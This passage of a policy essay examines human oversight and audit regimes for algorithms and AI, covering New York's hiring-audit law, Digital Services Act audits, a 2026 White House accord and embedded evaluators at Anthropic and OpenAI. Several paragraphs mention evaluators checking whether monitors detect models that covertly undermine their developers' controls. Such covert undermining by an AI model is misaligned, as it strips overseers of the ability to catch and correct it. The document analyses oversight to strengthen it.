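Ben Green, who ran the bail and lending experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies assume they can.

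His second objection is that an oversight rule can make a flawed system politically acceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful fraud-detection model can answer its critics by promising that an official will review every case. If the official cannot detect the model's errors, the promise protects the agency and the supplier while the errors continue. The official may also take the blame, as in Elish's crumple zone.

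Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in a particular decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the justification, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. If the evidence was missing or unfavourable, adding a human reviewer would not be enough to let the agency go ahead.

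One reply is that oversight can be improved without being abandoned. Laux argued in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should plan for fallible overseers as democracies plan for fallible officials, using measures such as limited mandates, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. This is compatible with much of Green's proposal. The main difference is whether an agency must show that its safeguards work before it starts.

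Green's evidence requirement is demanding, but the Swedish screening trial met something like it for one program and one task. A small agency could not afford a trial with 100,000 participants, though it could plant a few hundred errors in a pilot. A harder problem is that approval is given only once. It would need to lapse after major changes to the model, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit conclusions.

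Caseworkers also make mistakes when they decide claims without an algorithm, and nobody requires them to pass a trial first. If an AI system with imperfect oversight made fewer serious errors than the existing staff, refusing to approve it would harm claimants. But to find out whether it did, the agency would have to collect the evidence Green asks for.

### New York City's hiring law

Evidence about compliance is available for some older laws, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to select candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and races. The law sets no minimum result,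 so an employer could publish a very poor result and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so a determined job-seeker could have found an audit for only 4.6% of the employers.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and that it therefore needs no audit. Outsiders cannot check this, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

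The experiments on hiring suggest a problem with the exemption. A recruiter who follows a biased recommendation may sincerely believe that she made the decision herself. Human involvement removes the duty to test the software even though the software may still influence the decision, which is close to what Green feared.

Enforcement did little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that a tool rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints will receive few. Staff at the city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools.

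The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They did not prove that each was a violation, but a few doubtful judgements would not explain so large a difference. The department's check was missing most of what it was meant to find, and this came to light only when the auditors repeated it.

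### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires more demanding independent audits of very large platforms and search engines. They take place at least once a year and cover each of the platform's duties, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks its own systems create. The platform pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the report, with confidential details removed, and explain how it will respond to criticism.

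The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The first reports, published in late 2024, generally found that platforms complied with most but not all of their duties. A platform reported to have "failed its audit" can therefore have had a serious failure or one lapse among dozens of duties.

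The audit reports have the usual limits of assurance work. They offer reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. Auditors test samples and rely partly on information from the platform. Their conclusions cover a past year, and the algorithms may have changed since.

Audits are also limited because some of the duties are vague. When the law requires "reasonable" measures against a risk, somebody has to decide what is enough. The platform gives the auditor its own benchmarks for judging compliance before the audit starts. The auditor can reject them but has few established standards to use instead. A positive conclusion may therefore show that the platform followed a sensible process without showing that fewer users came to harm. The platforms' reported error rates raise a similar difficulty.

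### Audit laws in Illinois and California

American states are starting to pass laws on auditing the companies that develop the most capable models. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028, which will create demand for them. California passed laws in 2026 that create what Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls an "AI auditor validation process", in effect a register meant to show customers which auditors are fit to do the work.

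A law can require audits and register auditors without setting the standard a company must meet to pass. For a hybrid scheme, that standard would define the harms the automated auditor must detect, the share it may miss, and the evidence needed to show that people respond to its flags. If the state leaves those choices to the company and its auditor, a developer could meet its legal duty with an audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. Registration has a similar weakness if it records an auditor's qualifications but nobody inspects a sample of the auditor's work. The PCAOB carries out such inspections in financial auditing.

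### The White House accord

The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

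The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator tests the same things. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

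The accord's structure is recognisably the Three Lines Model with an external auditor added. One important difference is that the accord requires the external auditor and the board committee to be independent, but not the internal team. A company could therefore ask the engineers who built a monitor to check it, and their report would still reach the board as the second layer.

The accord is about a page long. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no methods and no duty to publish what they find. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor reports a serious problem, creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

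On 3 December, the White House announced some dates after its officials had met the companies, according to a Reuters report published by CNA.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
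| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

When the White House announced these deadlines, Anthropic and OpenAI had already made progress towards one of the milestones by bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI said that its agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whether this meets the milestone is debatable, because OpenAI's evaluators will mainly examine how its models behave and how it monitors them, while the accord also mentions controls against biological and chemical threats. The accord does not say how much of a company's safety work the external auditor has to cover.

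To meet the December milestone for internal controls, companies need only announce a process. They will have another month to agree on minimum standards, and the board committee may meet on the day those standards are due. If it meets then, it can check whether the controls exist and who is responsible for them, but it will have almost no results to judge.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

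Both companies had made a more specific promise before they signed the accord. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and can follow a model through training, read internal records and question staff.

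Testing organisations had been asking for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst failures occur while the company is using the model internally. A pre-release test could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, for example. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider who sees only the model cannot check these. Apollo is paid to do this kind of testing and would gain from more of it, but its argument about timing is sound.

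The arrangements so far differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the company's risks | Six staff with employee-like access; may publish without approval |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | At an early stage |
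| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Investigate whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls | Six staff for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in a large training run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce, a research organisation | OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, a research company | OpenAI | Analyse models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

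METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

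That right to object matters because a redaction can remove the one fact that makes a finding serious. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. METR's terms are a reasonable compromise if it rarely objects. If it objected often, readers would know that something was wrong but would have no way to tell what it was.

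OpenAI's programme has attracted more criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the evaluators' tasks are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. The evaluators also have no access to the company's internal messages. If Apollo's staff are approached by an employee who is not on an approved list, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would probably hesitate to approach them.

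Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently dismissed him, so he may have a grievance, but Von Arx makes much the same complaint. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and considers their work valuable, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

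Even narrow access could produce useful evidence about hybrid schemes. Apollo will see behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged and records of how the company intervened, and will assess whether the existing safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. It could use those records to work out how many flags someone dealt with and how long that took. OpenAI has not published these figures for its long-running model. Apollo would need planted cases to learn what the monitors had missed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may also explain the limits of its access in public, so readers should be able to tell how much its conclusions cover.

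Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic raise another doubt. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. AI auditing has no equivalent of the central fund that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

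### Are voluntary arrangements worth having?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. Within about two months of the first pledge, outsiders were working inside two of the leading companies, while the EU's oversight duties had slipped to late 2027. The Mondaq article also argues that a general requirement for effective controls and independent tests may last longer than detailed technical rules, which could be out of date before they take effect. Developers know things about their systems that regulators do not. If they work out the methods with evaluators, legislators could later write tested methods into law, a step that the accord says may make sense over time.

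Critics reply that a company can stop the evaluations whenever the results become inconvenient. It chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may examine and can decline to renew the agreement. This control is most likely to matter when a finding would delay a profitable release, which is also when an independent opinion is most valuable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts part of the criticism, warning that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources or if their findings have no influence on decisions.

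Cooperation between the companies carries an antitrust risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company might use that risk as an excuse to leave the shared standards vague. A law requiring the same controls of everyone would largely remove that excuse.

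New York's hiring law suggests that making a duty compulsory is not enough if employers can decide that it does not apply to them and the regulator rarely checks. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation. To achieve more than New York's law, the Act would have to specify which systems it covers, provide staff to check compliance, and require companies to publish enough for outsiders to repeat part of the evaluation. The six signatories could start publishing this information without waiting for Congress. When they name their auditors, they could also publish what each auditor may examine, who pays and who can change the report.
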